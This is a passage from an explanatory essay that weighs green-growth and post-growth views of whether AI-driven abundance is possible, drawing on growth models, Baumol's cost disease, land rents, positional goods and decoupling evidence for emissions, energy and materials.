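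In AI research, "the alignment problem" is the difficulty of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the economy is also misaligned, because it pursues growth at the expense of wellbeing and the environment. They cite assessments that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, the limits within which scientists consider human development safe, while billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs. Companies competing for profit and speed in such an economy can hardly expect the AI they develop to serve other goals.

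On the environment, O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI able to do almost any intellectual task could make economic growth explosive. Because growth is hard to separate from resource use, the result could be catastrophic. AI would also make production more efficient, but they expect firms to respond by producing and selling more, and the extra output would probably far outweigh the savings. They also see a danger in the near-zero prices that Musk promises. Unless something else restrains consumption, the "radical abundance" that Hassabis expects could lead people to consume so much more that ecosystems collapse.

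How serious this danger is depends on how much growth AI causes. O'Neill and colleagues compare forecasts that range from a few per cent of extra GDP over a decade to explosive growth. They attribute the gap mainly to AI researchers expecting human-level AI, which most economists do not. An AI boom would also undercut their third reason, because growth in rich countries would no longer be slowing, but it would make their first reason more urgent.

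O'Neill and colleagues also warn that developing advanced AI in a growth-seeking economy amounts to training it to pursue exponential growth. This is the weakest claim in the paper. Developers train models on text, human feedback and tasks, not on GDP, and the paper presents no experiment in which a model adopts the goals of the economy around it. The paper's environmental argument does not need this claim, because competing firms have a strong incentive to use even a perfectly obedient AI to expand.

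Their criticism of existing research is stronger. In a review they cite, more than 80% of studies portrayed AI's effects on the environment as positive, but most looked at particular uses of AI and ignored its effects on the economy as a whole. The same gap weakens Stern's case for AI. A program can save energy by running a power grid more efficiently while the wider AI boom raises energy use.

O'Neill and colleagues think advanced AI could bring abundance to everyone, and that this is more likely in a post-growth economy, with remedies such as caps on resource use. They accept a version of the needs claim, but they think endless growth is the wrong goal even if it is possible.

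### Where the two views part

Advocates of green growth and post-growth both accept that poorer countries need to develop, and both think much of the technology needed to stop climate change already exists. O'Neill and colleagues blame slow progress on economic structures, misinformation and vested interests, while Stern puts more weight on a lack of investment.

They disagree most about how fast decoupling can go. Stern has long argued that stopping growth would not solve climate change (López, 2015, *Zero growth wouldn't bring the world anywhere near the necessary reduction*). He told LSE Business Review that the world emits 50 or 51 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. If output stopped growing and nothing else changed, emissions would stay at that level.

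Environmental pressure equals GDP times intensity, which is the pressure per unit of GDP. The table shows how much difference growth makes, using a 90% cut in emissions over 25 years as an example.

| World GDP growth per year | GDP after 25 years (now = 100) | Fall in intensity needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 8.8% |
| 2% | 164 | 10.6% |
| 3% | 209 | 11.5% |
| 10% | 1,083 | 17.1% |

Stern expects world growth of about 3% a year. If only the rich countries stopped growing and poorer ones kept growing as before, world growth would be roughly 2%. The post-growth policy would therefore reduce the required fall in intensity only modestly, from 11.5% to 10.6% a year, though the table treats every dollar of output as equally polluting and leaves out any effect on trade. If an AI boom doubled the economy every year, the rate at which Davidson and Hadshar think robots could multiply,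 intensity would have to fall by 54% a year.

By Jackson's figures, the carbon emitted per dollar of world output fell by 35% over half a century, or about 0.9% a year. Even with no economic growth, it would have to fall ten times faster to meet the target in the table. Jackson doubts this is realistic, because no such rate has ever been achieved. Stern thinks the past is a poor guide, because clean power was expensive for most of that time and policy was weak.

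Supporters of green growth also argue that growth itself can bring emissions intensity down. If every new power plant, factory and vehicle were made and run without emissions, growth would add none, and intensity would fall as GDP rose. The world would still have to replace its old equipment, but that task would be no larger at 10% growth than at zero. What India builds therefore matters a great deal. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that everything new will be clean. In a boom, new solar farms may supply new data centres while old coal plants keep running, and even clean factories use land and metal.

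Stern and O'Neill and colleagues both expect efficiency to raise productivity and therefore growth. Stern welcomes this, but O'Neill and colleagues worry about the rebound effect, in which the added growth cancels some of the savings. Suppose a factory that uses 100 units of energy halves its energy use per product, and lower prices then raise its sales by 40%. It now uses 70 units instead of 50, so rebound has cancelled 40% of the expected saving. If the factory runs on coal power, the extra 20 units add to climate change, but if it runs on solar power, they do little harm to the climate. The importance of rebound therefore depends on its size, which O'Neill and colleagues assume to be large without estimating it, and on how clean the energy supply is.

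The two views also differ on how much extra income matters in rich countries. O'Neill and colleagues argue that once people's basic needs are met, social relationships predict their wellbeing much better than additional consumption does. Many surveys find that life satisfaction rises by about the same amount each time income doubles. An extra $10,000 a year would then raise life satisfaction about seven times as much for someone who earns $10,000 as for someone who earns $100,000, though the richer person would still gain a little.

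Daly's distinction between wants makes even that small gain doubtful. If richer people are more satisfied partly because they are ahead of their neighbours, raising everyone's income would cancel that part of the benefit. Comparing rich and poor people at one moment cannot separate the benefit of having more from the benefit of having more than others. A better test is whether people in rich countries become more satisfied over the decades as average incomes rise, and economists have disagreed about the answer since the 1970s. The case for post-growth depends more on that answer than the case for green growth does, because post-growth means giving up income that may still improve lives in rich countries, whereas most of the growth Stern has in mind would go to people who are still poor.

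## The economists' case that scarcity will persist in other goods

Even with ample clean energy and metal, very cheap intelligence would not necessarily make everything cheap. Most products combine several inputs, and AI lowers the cost of only some of them. Economists have studied such uneven progress since the 1960s, and their work is mainly relevant to the claim that prices will fall to near zero.

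### Baumol's cost disease

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) divided the economy into activities where output per hour of work rises every year, such as manufacturing, and activities where it hardly rises, such as live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes its five players a total of two and a half hours of work, and audiences would object to attempts to reduce that time.

Suppose a factory worker and a horn player both earn $30 an hour. The factory worker makes ten lamps in that time, and the horn player spends two and a half hours on each concert. Labour costs $3 per lamp and $75 per concert. If factory productivity doubles and wages double with it, a lamp still costs $3, but a concert costs $150, because orchestras have to match other employers' wages to keep their players. The same concert now costs as much as 50 lamps, up from 25. In Baumol's model this ratio rises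 without limit. If people keep buying concerts and lamps in the same proportion, more and more of the workforce has to move into music, and economic growth per worker slows towards zero.

American prices fit the pattern. College tuition has more than tripled since 1997, while the price of televisions has fallen by 98%, according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed*. Tuition also depends on student aid and public funding, so the cost disease probably explains only part of the increase.

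The cost disease is less harmful than its name suggests. In a 2012 book quoted in Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold*, Baumol argues that society can always afford the services whose costs rise, because productivity gains elsewhere make it richer. The concert in the example still costs two and a half hours' wages. People spend a larger share of their income on such services, but they can buy as much of them as before, and more lamps too. The cost disease is therefore compatible with the high-income claim, but much harder to reconcile with near-zero prices.

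AI could also weaken the cost disease. Costs stay high where labour is the product. Baumol's clearest case was teaching, because people judged schools by their class sizes. If pupils learned as well from software, teaching would become more productive, as manufacturing has. Wages keep pace with productivity only while employers compete for workers. If robots did most jobs, musicians might have no better-paid alternative, and concerts could become cheaper. The cost disease is therefore a better guide to a partly automated economy than to the fully automated one that Musk describes.

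### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's reasoning to AI and suggest that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a fixed fraction of the tasks people still do each year. Workers eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of national income, because the few left to them are essential and expensive.

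Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, calls such tasks weak links. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because rubber seals had stiffened in the cold, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

A small formula shows how a weak link limits output. Suppose a product needs intellectual work, *x*1, and physical work, *x*2, which are equally important and substitute poorly for each other:

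Y = 1 / (0.5/*x*1 + 0.5/*x*2)

If both inputs are 1, output is 1. If AI raises intellectual work to 10 while physical work stays at 1, output rises to 1.82, and at 100 it reaches 1.98. With unlimited intellectual work, the first term in the brackets disappears and output is 1/0.5, or 2, only double the starting level.

Prices change far more than output does. In a competitive market, the price of an input equals what one more unit of it adds to production, which at the start is 0.5 for both intellectual and physical work. When intellectual work reaches 100, another unit of it adds only 0.0002, while another unit of physical work adds 1.96. The price of intellectual work has therefore fallen by 99.96%, and the price of physical work has almost quadrupled.

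All of this depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, the value in the formula above, when one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, its relative use rises by only about 5%. The table shows output at other elasticities, with physical work fixed at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if *x*1 = 10 | Output if *x*1 = 100 | Output if *x*1 is unlimited |
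|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 4.46 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | Unlimited |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, the scarce input caps output however plentiful the other becomes. If it is 1 or above, output can grow without limit as long as one input does. Much of the dispute between economists and growth optimists is about which case applies to AI.

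Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Most estimates of how well machinery replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that different tasks replace each other even less easily. They also point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 despite enormous gains in computing power, as one would expect if the elasticity were below 1. But these figures come from decades when computers could do only a small part of most jobs. Extra navigation software will never replace a lorry's fuel, but a machine that can do everything a driver does replaces the driver completely. The historical estimates are good evidence about how poorly inputs like software and fuel replace each other, but weak evidence about how often AI and robots will replace workers completely.

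When abundant goods are poor substitutes for scarce ones, even extreme automation adds surprisingly little to output. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calculates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. For all intellectual work, which makes up a third of the economy, Jones and Tonetti put the gain at just under a fifth. But that calculation assumes no workers move into the remaining tasks. Davidson and Hadshar expect former office workers to double the manual workforce, which would raise the gain to about 48% under the same formula if the amount of equipment stayed the same.

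### How fast the economy could grow

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040 if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Jones raised this figure to 13% in slides from May, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also dates the 13% figure to 2040. Growth keeps accelerating after that, and in the March simulation income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume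 is 0.5% a year.

Infinite income is not a physical forecast. The model has no separate inputs for land, ore or energy, so nothing in it limits production once machines can do every task. It therefore doesn't support the claim of endless growth, and it can't show whether land or energy would become the next weak link.

### When automation raises rents

A rent, in the economist's sense, is what an owner earns from something because it is scarce, beyond the cost of providing it. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, asks what happens to rents when machines make other goods cheap. The model has an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can consume directly or use to make the automated good. If people share the same preference between land and the general resource, then:

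total rent = *k* × (general resources − spending on automated goods)

Here *k* measures how strongly people want land compared with the general resource. Rents therefore rise only if people spend less in total on automated goods, which a lower price does not guarantee.

If a town has general resources worth 100, spends 40 of that on automated goods, and *k* is 1, its land rents are 60. The table shows what happens if the price of automated goods halves.

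| Residents' response to the lower price | Spending on automated goods | Land rents |
|---|---|---|
| They buy 25% more | 25 | 75 |
| They buy twice as much | 40 | 60 |
| They buy three times as much | 60 | 40 |

Which row applies depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra units. If they soon have enough, they spend the savings competing for land. If cheap goods make them want many more, they spend the savings on automated goods and rents fall. This is a problem for Musk's argument about money, because when machines make more than anyone could consume, spending on automated goods shrinks towards nothing and rents reach their maximum, which is 100 in this town.

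For computing, Song distinguishes a fixed stock of chips from a fixed limit on what the chips can produce. If better software keeps getting more out of each chip and demand does not grow, the chips stop being scarce and their rent disappears, falling from 64 to almost zero in Song's example. If total output has a ceiling and users want more than it allows, the rent persists, and in the example it rises from 446 to 607. A data centre that cannot get a larger grid connection could face such a ceiling, and the rent might then go to whoever owns the connection. All of Song's numbers come from simulations with chosen inputs, so they can't be used to predict how high real rents will go.

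The model also leaves out new construction. Where planners allow taller buildings, builders can put more homes on the same land, so the model exaggerates the problem for housing there. It is more accurate for the land itself.

Land ownership also matters. In Song's model, each person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the land. Suppose a town has 100 residents with the same purchasing power, and the two weights are equal. A resident with no land then gets 0.5% of the housing sites, half the average. Government cheques can raise that resident's purchasing power but create no new sites. This also affects the claim about needs, because housing is a need and every home stands on land.

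### Positional goods

Some scarcity would remain even if builders could make land. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called goods positional when their value depends on their scarcity or on ranking their owner above others. The largest house in town, Daly's example, is a positional good. So is education, to the extent that people study to get ahead of other applicants.

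Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 prestigious posts, and employers choose those with the most schooling. If every applicant studies for another year, the same 100 people get the posts after a combined 1,000 years of extra study. The applicants may have learned something useful, and a free AI tutor would make studying cheaper, but there would still be only 100 posts. More supply cannot solve the problem, because one applicant can move up the ranking only if another moves down.

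More contests can ease the scarcity of top positions, because each new sport or online community creates its own champions and people can care about different rankings. But when many people want the same position, most of them still won't get it.

Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, cite the concert company Live Nation, which drew a record 159 million fans in 2025, as evidence that spending is already moving towards things machines cannot copy. This is weak evidence that AI caused the shift, since concerts could be growing for many other reasons. The record attendance also shows that promoters can supply more seats, although they cannot multiply the front-row seats at a particular singer's show.

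### Evidence that bottlenecks move

Science is a natural place to look for such a shift, because AI can speed up proposing ideas more than testing them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in research. It draws on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, so it is better evidence of what insiders expect than of how long ideas now wait to be tested.

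Science could speed up even if testing became a bottleneck. A laboratory that used to propose 10 hypotheses a year and test 8 might now propose 50 and test 12. Its backlog of untested ideas would grow much faster, but it would be testing 50% more hypotheses than before and could pick the most promising ones.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the argument about validation to the whole economy and argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, human checking, would limit growth. This limit is more serious in some fields than in others. Software can check a formal mathematical proof from start to finish, but a trial of whether a drug works over five years still takes five years.

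Jobs can shift in the same way. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. When machines do some of a worker's tasks, the remaining tasks can become more valuable, but this can't protect workers once machines do all of their tasks.

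### The optimists' reply

Growth optimists accept that bottlenecks exist but expect AI to remove them one after another. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at all tasks at once. In reality, companies would concentrate their research on a task that holds up the whole economy, because automating it would be hugely profitable. The model also leaves out AI systems that work like additional employees, whose numbers could grow as fast as investors paid for computing. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

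Others have started to build one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than double Jones's fastest case, mainly because automation comes earlier. If robots can build more robots, physical labour need not keep limiting output in the formula above, which gives an output of 100 when both inputs are 100.

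This is a strong reply to Jones and Tonetti, because the scarce input in their model is human labour, which AI and robots are meant to replace. Their simulations end in explosive growth once no essential task needs a person. The two sides therefore differ mostly about when the last tasks will be automated, and whether all of them will be. But experts who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that differing beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the disagreement among experts than differing beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

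The reply is weaker for inputs other than labour. AI will not create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out. Robots can still make land less scarce in practice, for example by building taller homes or faster railways that bring distant land within reach. They can also build power stations, though electricity shortages may last for years before then. But positional goods, such as villas with the best view of the bay, will stay scarce however many villas robots build.

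### Whether money could lose its role

The prices of many products, from software to furniture, could fall to near zero if AI and robots did all the work and materials and energy were also cheap. Money would still matter, because people would spend what they saved on whatever remained scarce.

Suppose households spend 80% of their income on goods that machines can make and 20% on things in fixed supply, such as good locations. If the machine-made goods became free and incomes stayed the same, households could spend five times as much on the things in fixed supply, and the price of those things could rise up to fivefold. People would therefore still worry about money, even though almost everything in the shops would be free.

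A government could abolish money anyway and share out the best locations by lottery, by queue or with an equal budget of points. Song considers points that people cannot trade, which would stop the rich from outbidding everyone else. But someone who cared little about a sea view could not sell the right to it and buy something they wanted more. People might prefer such a system for its fairness, but it would still ration scarce goods.

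## Has economic growth separated from emissions and material use?

The high-income claim depends on whether everyone could consume at rich-country levels without a matching rise in pollution and mining. Advocates of green growth and post-growth disagree about this mainly because they disagree about how fast emissions and resource use per unit of GDP can fall. Measurements of carbon dioxide, energy and raw materials show that growth has so far separated most clearly from carbon dioxide emissions and least from mineral use.

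### Carbon dioxide

The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British research group, compared countries' emissions and GDP in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement on climate change, with those in 2023. ECIU's *10 Years Post-Paris* covers 113 countries, which together have over 97% of world GDP and 93% of emissions. The data are consumption-based, according to a companion piece, *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*. If a country closes its steelworks and imports steel instead, the emissions from making that steel still count toward its total.

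ECIU divides a country's final emissions by its initial emissions, does the same for GDP, and then divides the first result by the second. An index below 1 counts as decoupling. For example, if emissions rise from 100 to 105 while GDP rises from 100 to 120, the index is 0.875.

| | Decade before Paris | 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with absolute decoupling | 32 | 43 |
| Countries with relative decoupling | 35 | 40 |
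| Share of world GDP in countries with absolute decoupling | 38% | 46.3% |
| Share of world GDP in countries with either kind | 77% | 92% |

World emissions still rose, because the 43 countries with absolute decoupling produce only 36.1% of them. If those countries cut their emissions by 10% and everyone else's grew by 10%, the total would rise by almost 3%. The count also treats a 1% cut in emissions the same as a 50% cut. It is good evidence that economies can grow while their emissions fall, but the count doesn't show that emissions are falling fast enough.

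Rich countries' emissions have fallen even after adjusting for trade, so the decline did not come only from moving factories abroad. Our World in Data's *Many countries have decoupled economic growth from CO₂ emissions* (2021) gives two main reasons for it. Some countries' energy use stayed flat or fell as their economies grew, and, more importantly, they replaced fossil fuels with low-carbon energy.

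A newer count, in *Global carbon budget* from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, had a similar result. Between 2016 and 2025, 40 economies significantly cut their fossil carbon dioxide emissions while growing, up from 22 in the decade to 2015. The 40 economies produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions.

Growth in world carbon dioxide emissions has slowed a great deal. *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) reports that from 1960 to 2014 world GDP grew by 3.5% a year and emissions by 2.5%, so emissions per unit of GDP (intensity) fell by about 1% a year. Between 2000 and 2014 both grew by about 2.8% a year, and intensity did not fall. Over the past decade total emissions grew by 0.3% a year, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. If GDP grew by about 3% a year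 over that decade, intensity fell by roughly 2.6% a year.

The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The decline may not last. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, and attributes the expected fall largely to the conflict in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and reduced oil use. Peat fires and forest damage will probably push total carbon dioxide emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, which is a more durable change.

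### How fast is fast enough?

*Is green growth happening?* (Vogel and Hickel, 2023) is the best-known attempt to test for sufficient decoupling. It covers 36 high-income countries from 2013 to 2019, a period that avoids the financial crisis and the pandemic. Only 11 had a sustained fall in consumption-based emissions while GDP rose every year: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

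Those 11 countries cut emissions by an average of 1.6% a year. If each continued at its own pace, they would take an average of 223 years to cut emissions by 95%. The fastest would take 73 years and the slowest 369.

Vogel and Hickel's 223-year estimate extends past trends, so it does not depend on any view about fairness. It is a poor forecast, though, because it assumes that the pace of seven particular years will last for two centuries. A somewhat faster pace makes a large difference, since cutting emissions by 5% a year would reduce them by 95% in about 58 years.

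Vogel and Hickel's other main results depend on a view about fairness. They take the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit with a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, divide it among countries by population, and subtract what each country emitted from 2020 to 2022. On current trends, the 11 countries would emit on average 27 times their remaining shares. To stay within those shares while their economies kept growing, they would have had to cut emissions intensity ten times faster by 2025.

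The answer depends heavily on the temperature limit and on how the budget is shared. The Global Carbon Project estimated the remaining budgets for three limits as of January 2026. If a country's budget equals *n* years of its current emissions and it cuts emissions by the same percentage every year, that cut must be at least 1/(*n* + 1) to stay within the budget. The table applies this formula to two ways of sharing the budget, using world emissions of 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025.

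| Warming limit | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Yearly cut if countries share the budget by current emissions | Yearly cut if everyone gets an equal share, for a country that emits twice the world average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 170 | 20% | 33% |
| 1.7°C | 525 | 7.5% | 14% |
| 2°C | 1,055 | 3.9% | 7.5% |

Sharing by current emissions favours rich countries, because the countries that pollute most get the most. Equal shares per person seem fairer, but Vogel and Hickel call them a minimum because they ignore rich countries' past emissions. Even the most lenient case in the table requires cuts of 3.9% a year, more than twice the 1.6% that the 11 countries averaged. The United Kingdom came close at 3.1%, and the fastest country reached 4%. Typical decoupling has therefore been too slow under very different assumptions, but the gap is not always tenfold. Vogel and Hickel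 themselves found that, for a limit of 1.7°C, intensity would have to fall almost four times as fast by 2025.

Whether growth appears green also depends on how emissions are counted. *Evaluating decoupling Evidence*, by Requena-i-Mora and Brockington, discusses a 2018 test by Stoknes and Rockström that calls growth "genuinely" green if GDP per tonne of carbon dioxide rises by about 5% a year. Some Nordic countries appeared to pass when the test counted only emissions within their borders. Tilsted and colleagues later showed that such results can change depending on how trade and shipping are treated, which gases are included and which years are chosen.

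Newer data don't show rich countries cutting emissions much faster. According to the Global Carbon Project, OECD emissions fell by about 1.5% a year from 2015 to 2024, almost the same pace as in Vogel and Hickel's 11 countries. This is somewhat encouraging, because the OECD includes many countries that failed their test. The bigger improvement has been outside the OECD, where emissions growth slowed from nearly 4.6% a year to just over 2%. In China, it slowed from 6.7% to nearly 2.5%.

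Vogel and Hickel conclude that rich countries should stop pursuing growth, but by their own figures this appears not to be enough. The United Kingdom's emissions per unit of GDP fell by 5.3% a year, so at that rate its total emissions would have fallen by 5.3% a year without growth. The country's share of the 1.5°C budget required cuts of 16% a year by 2025. Vogel and Hickel reply that post-growth policy would reduce particular kinds of consumption, such as air travel and large cars, rather than simply shrink GDP, and would use the freed workers and factories to build clean energy faster. They cite a scenario in which 30 European countries use 55% less energy by 2050 and together stay within their fair share. The approach could therefore work on paper, but the countries would still need much cleaner technology as well as lower demand.

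The results are more encouraging for the needs claim. People in poorer countries emit much less, so these countries can cut emissions more slowly and stay within equal shares. Vogel and Hickel expect that, with enough finance and technology, these countries could provide decent living standards for everyone within their carbon budgets.

### Energy and the work it does

Emissions can fall while energy use grows if the energy comes from clean sources. World energy use has kept growing, but more slowly than GDP, which is called relative decoupling. Bercegol and Brockway (2024), in *Metrics matter*, find that over the past hundred years world GDP grew by about 3% a year and energy use by about 2%. At those rates, GDP rises 19-fold in a century and energy use sevenfold.

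Haberl and colleagues searched more than 11,000 references and reviewed 835 studies of how GDP relates to resource use and emissions. Relative decoupling was common for materials and carbon dioxide, but long-lasting absolute decoupling was rare. They found no significant long-term decoupling for useful exergy.

Exergy is the amount of work, such as turning a wheel, that a quantity of energy can do. A kilowatt-hour of electricity can do a full kilowatt-hour of work, but a kilowatt-hour of heat at 80°C can do at most 0.17 kilowatt-hours when the surroundings are at 20°C. That fraction is 1 − 293/353, with the temperatures in kelvin. The closer something is to the temperature of its surroundings, the less work its heat can do.

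Energy changes form several times before people benefit from it. Crude oil is primary energy, the petrol in a car is final energy, and the motion of the wheels is useful energy. Useful exergy is the amount of work that can be done with the energy that remains at this last stage, after losses in refineries, power stations and engines.

Suppose an economy with a GDP of 100 converts 10% of its 100 units of primary exergy into 10 units of useful exergy. Engineers then raise the conversion rate to 15%, and GDP doubles. If useful exergy also doubles, to 20 units, the economy needs about 133 units of primary exergy. Primary exergy per unit of GDP has fallen by a third, but this apparent decoupling comes entirely from better conversion, because useful exergy per unit of GDP is unchanged.

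If economies work this way, energy intensity cannot fall forever, because conversion efficiency cannot exceed 100%. Raising it from 15% to 100% would make each unit of primary exergy deliver 6.7 times as much useful exergy. An economy growing by 3% a year would use up that gain in about 64 years, after which its energy use would have to grow as fast as GDP. This limit counts against the endless-growth claim but matters much less for the high-income claim, because sunlight supplies far more energy than people now use. Haberl and colleagues also report that improvements in conversion efficiency have slowed since the 1970s.

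The review provides less evidence for a fixed link between useful exergy and GDP than its size suggests. Only a small share of its 835 studies measured exergy, most of those covered one country or a few, and their results vary. Serrenho and colleagues found no trend in useful exergy per unit of GDP in Portugal from 1856 to 2010, while Guevara and colleagues found that it rose in Mexico. Warr and colleagues found that the ratio stopped rising in the 1970s and then fell in the four countries they studied. This fall is relative decoupling, which suggests the link can loosen.

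A well-insulated house, for example, needs less heat to stay at 20°C, so its residents are just as comfortable with less useful exergy. Economic models that include useful exergy explain past growth well, but this doesn't prove that GDP needs it in a fixed proportion. People may use more of it partly because they have become richer. Haberl and colleagues found that the many statistical tests on primary energy give conflicting results on whether energy use drives growth or growth drives energy use.

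### Materials

Growth has separated least from the use of raw materials. In its *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, the UN Environment Programme put world extraction at about 107 billion tonnes in 2024, more than three times the 1970 amount. The total combines biomass (such as crops and timber), fossil fuels, metal ores, and non-metallic minerals such as sand and gravel.

How closely material use follows GDP depends on which materials are counted. Krausmann and colleagues, whose work Haberl and colleagues review, found that GDP grew 22.8-fold between 1900 and 2005, while material use grew only 8.4-fold. Bercegol and Brockway argue that this measure of material use combines energy sources with other materials. Fossil fuels and much biomass supply energy, so their use grows more slowly as energy efficiency improves. When they counted only metals and other minerals, they found that use had grown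 about as fast as world GDP since 1900.

They made this calculation while correcting a much-cited 2016 paper by Ward and colleagues. That paper compared material use with GDP in current prices, so inflation made the economy appear to grow faster than it did. Its world figures for materials also covered only fossil fuels. Both mistakes exaggerated decoupling. With the right data, minerals showed no relative decoupling from GDP, and energy showed less than the paper had reported.

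Individual countries can separate growth from material use more than the world as a whole can, partly because they import goods made from materials extracted elsewhere. The material footprint corrects for this by counting those materials. Wiedmann and colleagues, whose study is included in the review by Haberl and colleagues, found that 1% more GDP went with 0.15% more material use in ordinary national accounts, but with a 0.6% larger material footprint.

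Requena-i-Mora and Brockington used newer footprint data for 105 countries from 1970 to 2022 and found 25 where the footprint per person rose with income up to a turning point and then fell. They then used two more flexible statistical methods to check whether each fall was clear and lasting. Ten of the 25 countries passed neither check, and only eight passed both: Bahrain, Benin, Cuba, Malta, Papua New Guinea, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

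Few of these countries are examples of green technology reducing material use. In the United Kingdom, Germany, Belgium, Austria and Spain, material use fell after the housing and financial crash of 2008 because less construction required less sand and cement. Shortages of fuel and imports held down material use in Cuba and Somalia. Higher export prices can raise incomes in a country such as Zambia without its people using more materials. Haberl and colleagues likewise found that material use generally fell in absolute terms only when growth was very low or the economy was shrinking.

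Across all 105 countries, a 1% rise in income per person went with a rise of about 0.5% in the material footprint, and slightly more at higher incomes. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington rightly stress that the footprint keeps rising, but it rises more slowly than income, which is clear relative decoupling. If this relationship continued to hold, people with ten times today's income would use a little over three times as much material. That is far less than the tenfold increase implied by Bercegol and Brockway's mineral figures, but it would still raise world extraction from 107 billion to almost 350 billion tonnes a year.

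In Britain, whether economic growth appears to have separated from the footprint depends on the period studied. From 1990 to 2021, the footprint per person fell once income passed about $31,000 per person, and data starting in 1970 show the same pattern. When Requena-i-Mora and Brockington extended the series back to 1875, they found that the footprint rose almost in step with income over the whole period. The estimated turning point moved to $126 million per person, far above any realistic income for a country. They conclude that the recent fall is a temporary fluctuation.

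This conclusion is too strong. There are no direct footprint data from before 1970, so the paper estimates earlier footprints from records of domestic material use, trade, household spending, investment and services. More importantly, a curve fitted to 149 years will point upwards if material use rose for most of them, whether or not the recent fall is permanent. Only about eight years of data lie far enough to the right of the curve to test for a lasting fall, so the test fails, in the paper's words, "by design". The paper's definition of structural decoupling also requires the footprint to fall on average over a country's whole industrial history. Britain could meet that only by using less material per person than it did in the 1870s. The housing crash is better evidence that the fall may not last, and another building boom would be a good test.

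Even a permanent fall in material use might not be enough. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington compare countries with possible world limits of 25, 50 and 100 billion tonnes a year, or about 3, 6 and 13 tonnes per person. The United Kingdom and the other rich countries they highlight exceed all three per-person limits, and the world as a whole already extracts more than 100 billion tonnes a year. But Requena-i-Mora and Brockington treat these limits only as scenarios, and nobody has derived them from a physical threshold the way scientists derive a carbon budget from a temperature.

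Material use is measured by weight, so a tonne of gravel counts as much as a tonne of ore whose processing leaves toxic waste. If a country cuts its use of gravel from 1,000 tonnes to 900 and doubles its use of a toxic ore from 10 tonnes to 20, its total falls by 9%, although the environmental damage has probably increased. The total can also rise while the damage falls, as when a city lays a lot of gravel for a railway that replaces car traffic. Haberl and colleagues therefore distinguish between decoupling growth from resource use and decoupling it from the impacts of that use. A filter on a chimney, for example, reduces pollution without reducing the amount of coal burned.

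Using fewer materials usually reduces environmental damage, since there is less to mine, process and throw away. But total tonnage is a poor measure of pollution. It better reflects how much digging and hauling an economy needs, which matters a lot for the high-income claim because homes, roads and machines for everyone would take a great deal of digging, whatever the damage per tonne.

### What AI-driven growth would require

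The table shows how fast intensity would have to fall to cut emissions by 5% a year at three rates of economic growth. A 5% annual cut would halve emissions in about 13.5 years.

| GDP growth per year | Fall in intensity needed per year | How much cleaner new equipment has to be than existing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.8% | 80% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 88% |
| 30% | 26.9% | 95% |

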